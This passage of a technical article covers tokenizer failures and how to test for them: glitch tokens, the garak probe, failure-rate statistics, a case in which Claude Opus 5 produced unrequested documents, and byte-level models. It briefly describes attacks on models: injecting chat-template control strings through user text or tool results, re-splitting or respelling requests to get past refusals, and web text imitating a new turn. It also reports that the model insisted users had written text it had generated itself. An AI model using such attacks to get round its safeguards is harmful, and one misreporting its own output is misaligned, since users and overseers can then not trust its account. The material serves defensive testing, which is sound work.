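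However, TokenMonster's lead is partly an effect of the measure. Its model answered only 76% of the original questions correctly, the lowest share, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Combining each model's original accuracy with its average loss gives an estimated accuracy on the altered questions of about 63% for TokenMonster and roughly 62% to 67% for the other models. These estimates are rough because the two averages weight the questions differently, but they suggest that someone choosing a tokenizer should look at the remaining accuracy as well as the share lost.

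### A practical test plan

Developers can't train fourteen models to check one product. The following tests cover the main failures and work on a finished model.

| Test | What passes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips | Text comes back unchanged, and each ordinary token encodes to its own number | Tokenizer |
| Sweep of the whole vocabulary | The model repeats every token exactly | Vocabulary and an API |
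| Character-level tasks | Accuracy on words is high and no lower than on random strings of the same length | API |
| Unicode variants | The answer stays the same, or the product flags the characters | API |
| Control strings in untrusted text | The text never produces a reserved token number | Tokenizer and chat template |

**Round-trip tests**, which encode text and then decode it to check that it comes back unchanged, don't require running a model, so it makes sense to start with them. The test text should include program code, tabs, accents, emoji and every script users are likely to write in. Google's older T5 tokenizer would fail on code because it can't represent curly brackets. A tokenizer with NFKC normalization turns the superscript in "10²" into an ordinary 2, so the text comes back as "102". Developers may accept some of these changes, but they should know about them. Decoding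 each token and encoding it again also exposes unreachable tokens.

For the first pass of a vocabulary sweep, it is enough to ask the model to repeat each token. Adding the spelling and length tasks would bring the total to about 745,000 prompts for Qwen3.8-27B's 248,320 tokens. With the model's weights, a detector can first narrow the list to suspicious tokens. Without the weights, the tester should use the tokenizer to confirm that each string is still a single token inside the prompt. If the model fails on a token, the tester can try the same string split into other tokens. If the model then succeeds, that would confirm that the original token was the problem.

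**Character-level tasks.** A test should pair each word with a random string of the same length, as SyntaxBench does. If a model does badly on both, it probably has trouble counting. If it does worse on the words, long tokens are a likely cause. A tester with access to the model's weights can check this by giving each letter its own token. Misspelling famous words so that the correct answer changes helps catch memorized answers.

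**Unicode variants.** The test should cover several kinds of Unicode variant, because results on one kind are a poor guide to results on another. In TokSuite, the models lost 11% of their English accuracy on average with look-alike letters, about a fifth of what they lost with styled letters. The test should also include genuine Russian words, family emoji and text in Indian scripts, to check that any cleaning step leaves them intact.

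**Control strings.** The tester places the model's markers for turns, tool results and reasoning in a user message and in a tool result, builds the full prompt with the chat template, and checks the token IDs. The tester also tries altered spellings of the markers, as in the property tests for nameless tokenization. A tester with only API access can ask the model to copy the markers. A failed copy suggests a problem, but a correct copy doesn't prove that the markers were tokenized as ordinary text.

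### What the garak probe covers

garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses, includes a ready-made probe for glitch tokens. It prompts a model to repeat a string, using six similar wordings of the request ("Can you please repeat back the string ..."), and counts a failure if the model doesn't. The full version has about 140 strings, and a faster one uses 100 of them. Both are off by default, so a standard garak scan doesn't test for glitch tokens.

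The probe's strings date from 2023. Its documentation links to Rumbelow and Watkins' original post, and its list includes tokens they discovered in GPT-2's vocabulary, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " petertodd" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". Another tokenizer probably splits most of these strings into several ordinary tokens, so a model that uses it can pass easily and still have thousands of glitch tokens of its own. For example, the list includes none of the Chinese spam phrases in GPT-5's vocabulary. The probe is still useful for models that use GPT-2's tokenizer, but for any other model, testers should replace the strings with candidates from that model's vocabulary.

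### How many trials are enough?

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a true rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 trials in a row about once in twenty attempts. By the usual 95% standard, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. In general, n trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

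The trials also have to represent the inputs that matter. Sending one prompt 300 times measures only how reliably the model answers that prompt. Random sampling also finds rare tokens slowly. If one input in 100,000 triggers a failure, a tester would need about 300,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of finding one, so the plan is to test every token in the vocabulary directly.

### The Claude Opus 5 case

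In late July 2026, users of Claude Opus 5, then Anthropic's newest model, noticed that a message of three hyphens could make it write a long, unrequested document. One reply was a 10,601-character short story about a woman named Marisol. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) published a systematic test on 28 July. The blogger had Claude run the experiments, with 649 calls through Amazon Bedrock and 720 through Anthropic's API.

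The table shows the average length of the replies to different messages.

| Message | Output tokens |
|---|---|
| Two number signs (##) | 1,849 |
| Ten hyphens | 1,399 |
| Three hyphens | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
| Three equals signs | 464 |
| Three asterisks | 254 |
| Six others, including the HTML tag for a horizontal line | 84–223 |
| Two hyphens | 96 |
| One hyphen | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

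The strings at the top have a function in Markdown, a common way to format plain text, where ## starts a heading and three hyphens draw a line. The exact order is unreliable because the comparison used only 72 calls, and ten identical messages of three hyphens got replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens. The contrast between two and three hyphens is much clearer.

Several variants ruled out other explanations:

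- Two hyphens carry no more content than three, but the model replied that the message looked empty. A nearly empty message is therefore not enough to trigger the documents.
- The HTML tag also draws a horizontal line but had no such effect, so the idea of a dividing line isn't the trigger.
- The documents appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, which makes a fault in one company's serving software unlikely.
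- Some replies began in the middle of a word, which suggested that hidden text from the chat template was leaking out. But when a message ended with "layout: post" in the header of a web page, replies began with "_id" or "_title". The model was continuing the user's own last word.
- An ordinary sentence that broke off at "The quick brown fo" drew a remark about a cut-off message in all 12 calls. A similar break inside a document header drew a continuation, so an unfinished word alone isn't the cause either.

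The system prompt made the largest difference. Without one, three hyphens produced documents in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls on Anthropic's API. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" barely helped: with reasoning off, 9 of 12 calls still produced documents. With a one-line prompt telling the model it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, none of 24 calls did. By the formula above, the true rate with that prompt could still be as high as about 12%, but that is far below the rate without it.

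In the larger test on Anthropic's API, the model still produced documents in 10 of 12 calls with adaptive reasoning and no system prompt. Adding the "helpful assistant" prompt reduced that to one in 12. Reasoning had looked more effective in an earlier test on Bedrock by Austin's Nerdy Things, where the model asked for clarification at maximum reasoning effort. But that test made only four calls per condition, and four calls without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate of about 53%.

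#### Was it a glitch token?

Tang and colleagues list the case among their examples of glitch tokens in current models. They cite Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a post about a related message, "see the below" followed by a dash. Hruss instead interprets the behaviour as that of a base model completing an unfinished prompt. Asking for "the story below" produced a story. When users asked about the strange text, Claude insisted that they had written it.

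The tests fit Hruss's reading better. A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry, but many different strings set off this behaviour, including a phrase made of ordinary words. Three hyphens are also common in Markdown files, so their token is unlikely to be under-trained. The system prompt stopped the model from producing documents even though the user's message was unchanged and presumably had the same token numbers. The model seems to have treated the message as a document to complete rather than as part of a conversation.

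The blogger twice saw the same confusion in the opposite direction, when the model wrote a message from an imaginary user and then answered it as if a real user had sent it.

Tokenization could still play a part. Without access to Claude's tokenizer, outsiders can't send three hyphens as different tokens and compare the results. A simpler check is to ask the model to repeat or spell the string within an ordinary question, where a glitch token should cause problems too.

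The one-line prompt also may not stop every version of the problem. The blogger tested it on three hyphens, but "see the below" triggered the problem for some people in Claude's own app, which supplies a system prompt. Others couldn't reproduce it there, including a commenter on Hruss's post who failed more than 30 times but succeeded through the API.

Some users suspected that the replies contained other people's private messages. Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, considers this very unlikely because the invented messages were full of phrases Claude often uses, and many of those Nicholls received used personal details from the app's saved memory. Since 2 August, Nicholls has been unable to trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5, although the older Opus 4.8 still produced it. Anthropic may have fixed the newer model, but it had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote.

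## Would different training or byte-level models remove the failures?

Repairs to a finished model fix one vocabulary entry at a time. Developers who haven't started training can instead keep the tokenizer and change what the model learns from it, or drop subword tokens and train a model on bytes.

### Varying the split during training

During training, a model normally sees only the canonical split of each text. Subword regularization varies the split so that the model learns that different token sequences can spell the same word. One version, BPE-dropout (Provilkov et al., 2020), skips merge rules at random. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, "lowest" normally becomes [low, est]. If the tokenizer skips the rule that joins "lo" and "w", it produces [lo, w, est]. If it skips the rule that builds "es", it can't build "est" either, which leaves [low, e, s, t].

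*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how two other methods split a question with Llama 3's tokenizer. Slashes separate the tokens.

- Canonical: What / word / is / the / shortest / ?
- StochasTok: Wh / at / word / i / s / the / shortest / ?
- Uniform-K: What / w / o / rd / is / the / s / hort / est / ?

StochasTok, from Sims and colleagues, repeatedly picks a token and splits it into two smaller tokens, so it can't produce some splits. For example, if the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't split "revolution" into [re, vol, ution]. Uniform-K, from Steger and colleagues, takes a chosen number of extra cuts and gives the same chance to every split of the text with that many.

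The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice word puzzles, such as which of four words ends in "o". After fine-tuning on canonical splits, the model got 94.0% of questions right when they were split the same way, but only 64.2% when they were split at random. With Uniform-K at its strongest setting, it got 94.8% right on canonical splits and 97.6% on random ones. Small tokens may make these puzzles easier because they reveal more of the letters. When an attacker searched for the most harmful split, accuracy was 6.1% after canonical fine-tuning and 69.6% after Uniform-K.

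Varying the splits during pre-training had a clearer drawback. In a model with 50 million weights, StochasTok raised perplexity on ordinary text from 29.8 to 53.1, although it lowered perplexity on randomly split text from 474.7 to 30.3. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 37.8% to 33.0%. The model had learned to predict unusual splits as well as canonical ones, which left less probability for the canonical ones. Fine-tuning can avoid this by varying the splits only in the question.

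Even without any training, putting ten solved examples with random splits in the prompt raised a larger Llama model's accuracy on randomly split puzzles from 70.3% to 81.8%. On general benchmarks, most gains were a few points or less.

These results are about whether answers are correct. Wolf and colleagues found that the training would also have to include harmful prompts to protect refusals. Varying the splits should give leftover fragments such as " practition" more training, because the tokenizer would sometimes stop before completing " practitioner". Varying the splits can't help with a string that never appears in the training text.

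### Building spelling into the embeddings

Rabe and colleagues leave the tokens alone and change their embeddings. Their "spelling bee" embedding of a token t is the average of two parts:

e(t) = ½ [e_tok(t) + (1/α) Σᵢ Rᵢbᵢ].

The first part, e_tok(t), is the token's usual embedding. In the second part, bᵢ is a learned embedding for the token's i-th byte, and the sum covers the first 16 bytes. Rᵢ rotates bᵢ by an amount that depends on the byte's position, so "on" and "no" get different sums. The constant α keeps the two parts about equally large. All tokens share the same 256 byte embeddings, so what the model learns about the letters of "strawberry" also applies to "Strawberry".

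In models with up to about 800 million weights, this change was worth about 8% of the training compute. It more than doubled accuracy at counting letters and raised accuracy at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. But neither version of the model could reverse a single word, and both usually wrote it forwards.

Most of the general improvement came from information about which bytes a token contains, not their order. Test loss was 2.912 with ordinary embeddings, 2.897 with the full method, and 2.899 without the rotations. The spelling part alone gave 2.915, slightly worse than ordinary embeddings.

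Including a token's spelling in its embedding could also make under-trained tokens less harmful, because the byte embeddings are trained on every token. But half of such a token's embedding would still be untrained, and the method changes only the input side, so a model might recognize the string and still be unable to write it.

### Cleaning the vocabulary before training

The most direct way to prevent glitch tokens is to count how often each token occurs in the tokenized training text and remove the rare ones. But the tokenizer still needs some of them, because it uses single letters to write new words and builds longer tokens from leftovers such as "lo" in the toy vocabulary. It would therefore have to keep the merge rules for these leftovers and split any that appeared in its final output, much as GlitchPatch does.

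A cleaned vocabulary also may not stay clean, because developers reuse vocabularies with new training text, which can leave other tokens without examples. Benchmarks rarely contain under-trained tokens, so the benefit of cleaning is hard to see. These are probably the main reasons developers seldom clean a vocabulary thoroughly, although they rarely discuss the decision in public.

### How byte-level models limit the cost

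A byte-level model, such as ByT5 (Xue et al., 2022), needs only 256 input values and no merge rules. The drawback is that it has to process over four times as many positions as Llama 3 for the same text, because Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes.

With a fixed compute budget, a byte-level model has to be much smaller than a subword model. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained several models on the same text with about the same compute per byte. A subword model with 760 million weights averaged 53.3% on seven benchmarks, while a plain byte-level model had only 210 million weights and averaged 44.1%.

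Most newer designs therefore group bytes into patches. A small encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one list of numbers, a large network processes the patches, and a small decoder writes the output bytes. If the large network costs C_large per run, the two small ones together cost C_small per byte, and patches average p bytes, then

cost per byte ≈ C_large / p + C_small.

*Scratchpad Patching* (2026) explains that the number of patches largely determines the total computation, because the large network does most of it. That network runs once per patch, so 1,000 bytes take about 222 runs with 4.5-byte patches and 125 with 8-byte patches, compared with 1,000 runs without patches.

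The designs differ mainly in where they start a new patch. MEGABYTE (2023) starts one after a fixed number of bytes, so it can divide the same word differently each time it appears. SpaceByte (2024) starts one after spaces and similar characters, which doesn't suit languages written without spaces.

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), from Meta, groups bytes into patches (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024). It uses a small byte-level model to measure how uncertain the next byte is, and starts a new patch where this uncertainty is high. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" forms a patch of its own, and the "e" starts another that runs to the end of the name because the rest is easy to predict. This concentrates the large network's computation on the parts of the text that are hard to predict.

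H-Net, the model of Hwang and colleagues, learns the boundaries along with everything else. It compares the encoder's output at each byte with its output at the previous one:

pₜ = ½(1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁)).

Here qₜ and kₜ₋₁ are learned transformations of the two outputs, and their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A new patch starts when pₜ is at least 0.5. For example, a cosine of 0.8 gives pₜ = 0.1, which doesn't start a patch, while a cosine of −0.2 gives pₜ = 0.6, which does. A two-stage H-Net then groups these patches into larger ones in the same way.

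### How they compare with subword models

Two later projects made the comparison differently. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted Olmo 3, a finished subword model, into a byte-level one. They first trained a new encoder and decoder to imitate the original while keeping the large network fixed, then trained everything together. The conversion took less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two small models from scratch on the same ten billion bytes in the same order.

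The table pairs each byte-level model with its subword counterpart. The tests differ between rows, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Byte-level model | What the pair shares | General test | Subword | Byte | Character test | Subword | Byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT, 8B | Training compute | Average of 7 tasks | 60.0% | 61.1% | CUTE | 27.5% | 54.1% |
| Two-stage H-Net, 1.6B | Data and compute | Average of 7 tasks | 55.5% | 58.2% | – | – | – |
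| Bolmo, 7B | Original weights | Mathematics | 55.3% | 48.9% | CUTE and EXECUTE | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| Maliyawala and Lisal, 350M | Data, nearly equal compute | Recall of facts | 16.5% | 7.0% | CharBench | 40.0% | 53.7% |

The general scores are mixed. BLT's small lead came partly from extra computation at test time, because its developers lowered the uncertainty threshold to create more patches. Bolmo did worse in mathematics but slightly better in programming (40.7% against 39.5%). Its developers attribute most of its remaining losses to the additional training rather than the switch to bytes.

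Maliyawala and Lisal's subword model also predicted text better than their byte-level model, using 4.9% to 9.3% fewer bits per byte, though Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that this measure itself depends on the tokenizer. The byte-level model used fixed four-byte patches, which did worse than flexible ones in Hwang and colleagues' tests, so the result is weak evidence against newer designs. Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. When Maliyawala and Lisal scored the subword model on passages of code longer than those it had trained on, its result worsened from 0.600 to 0.843 bits per byte, and the byte-level model appeared to be better.

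In Wang, Luo and colleagues' *Byte Language Models* (2026), byte-level models without patches predicted text better than subword models of the same size but worse than subword models with the same training compute. Running the subword models' layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size, so much of the byte-level models' advantage seems to come from the extra computation.

Byte-level models have a more consistent advantage on character-level tasks, but they don't always do better. BLT and two other byte-level models of similar size, all trained from scratch, scored 47% to 49% on Bolmo's character tests, below Olmo 3's 56.0%, though Olmo 3 probably had much more training. Bolmo was trained on synthetic exercises similar to one of the tests, but it still beat a version of Olmo 3 trained further on the same data.

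BLT's results on individual CUTE tasks show where access to letters helps.

| Task | Subword model | BLT |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Replace a letter | 0.4% | 48.7% |
| Swap two letters | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Delete a letter | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| Insert a letter | 7.5% | 7.6% |

The subword model's 1.1% for spelling is suspiciously low, since the released Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of tokens correctly in Hiraoka and Inui's test. Pagnoni and colleagues' version had far less training and may have misunderstood the task. But although BLT could spell nearly every word, it was hardly better than the subword model at deleting and inserting letters.

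### Does any leading model read bytes?

No leading production model of late 2026 is known to read bytes directly. In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used subwords, and in November 2026 Maliyawala and Lisal called subwords the default. Smaller byte-level models are available, including Aleph Alpha's TFree-HAT 7B and EvaByte, which has 6.5 billion weights. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and SambaNova present EvaByte as a rival to subword models trained on five times as much data. But in later tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, it scored 27.0% in mathematics, about half of Olmo 3's score.

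Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, consider efficiency the main reason that alternatives to subword tokenization have been adopted slowly. Patches reduce the large network's work, but the decoder still writes one byte at a time, and each step has to load the decoder's weights from memory. In one of their remedies, the decoder drafts several bytes ahead, then the full model checks the draft in one run and keeps everything up to the first mistake. They estimate that this cuts memory traffic by up to 77% without affecting quality. The saving is relative to the original BLT, so it doesn't show that the new version is faster than a subword model.

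Minixhofer and colleagues argue instead that training data and methods for subword models improve so quickly that a byte-level model trained from scratch is soon out of date, which is why they converted an existing subword model. Rabe and colleagues add that complex new designs are risky for large training runs. The companies behind the leading models may have other reasons for keeping subword tokenization.

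### Which failures would remain?

A byte-level model would avoid most glitch tokens, because a rare username would no longer have its own embedding. However, some designs bring back embeddings for longer strings. For each byte, Bolmo adds the embedding of the longest token in Olmo 3's vocabulary that ends at that byte, so an under-trained embedding could still cause some interference. Rare words would also still be hard to learn.

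Alternative splits would disappear as well, since a text has only one UTF-8 byte sequence. An attacker couldn't get around a refusal by splitting a request differently, and saving an answer as text would no longer change its token IDs. But respelled or encoded requests would still get around refusals if safety training didn't cover them, and rewriting a tool call would still change its bytes.

A prompt that stops inside a word should cause less trouble for BLT, because its patches depend only on the bytes so far. "Hello wor" is divided into the same patches whether or not "ld" follows, while BPE can split the same text differently depending on what comes next.

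Byte-level models are less certain to fix arithmetic failures. Each digit has its own byte, but patch boundaries can still fall in awkward places. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) examined a one-stage H-Net on solutions to school mathematics problems. The model predicted 36.6% of the calculated results correctly when a patch began at the first digit and 51.2% when it didn't. The boundaries may not cause this difference, since H-Net might place them differently in harder problems.

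A byte-level model would still need to learn to count letters. It receives each r in "strawberry" as a separate byte, but it has to add up the three. Even after training on character tasks, Maliyawala and Lisal's byte-level model got 46.3% of them wrong.

Byte-level models might give better answers to speakers of languages that tokenizers handle badly. BLT scored 12.7 on translating Bengali into English, compared with 4.7 for the subword model. But UTF-8 favours English, because it uses one byte for an English letter and three for an Odia character. Grouping bytes into patches can reduce the resulting difference in computation, but doesn't necessarily remove it.

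Look-alike characters would still confuse a byte-level model, because the Latin a is byte 61 and the Cyrillic а is bytes D0 B0. The TokSuite model with ByT5's tokenizer lost more than half its accuracy on styled letters. Invisible characters would also still reach the model unless the software removed them.

A byte-level chat model would still need a way to mark who is speaking. If its turn markers were ordinary bytes, anyone could type them. Developers could reserve extra symbols outside the 256 byte values, but the software would have to prevent user text from being converted into them, as nameless tokenization does for subword models. Even then, the model might obey a web page whose text imitates a new turn.
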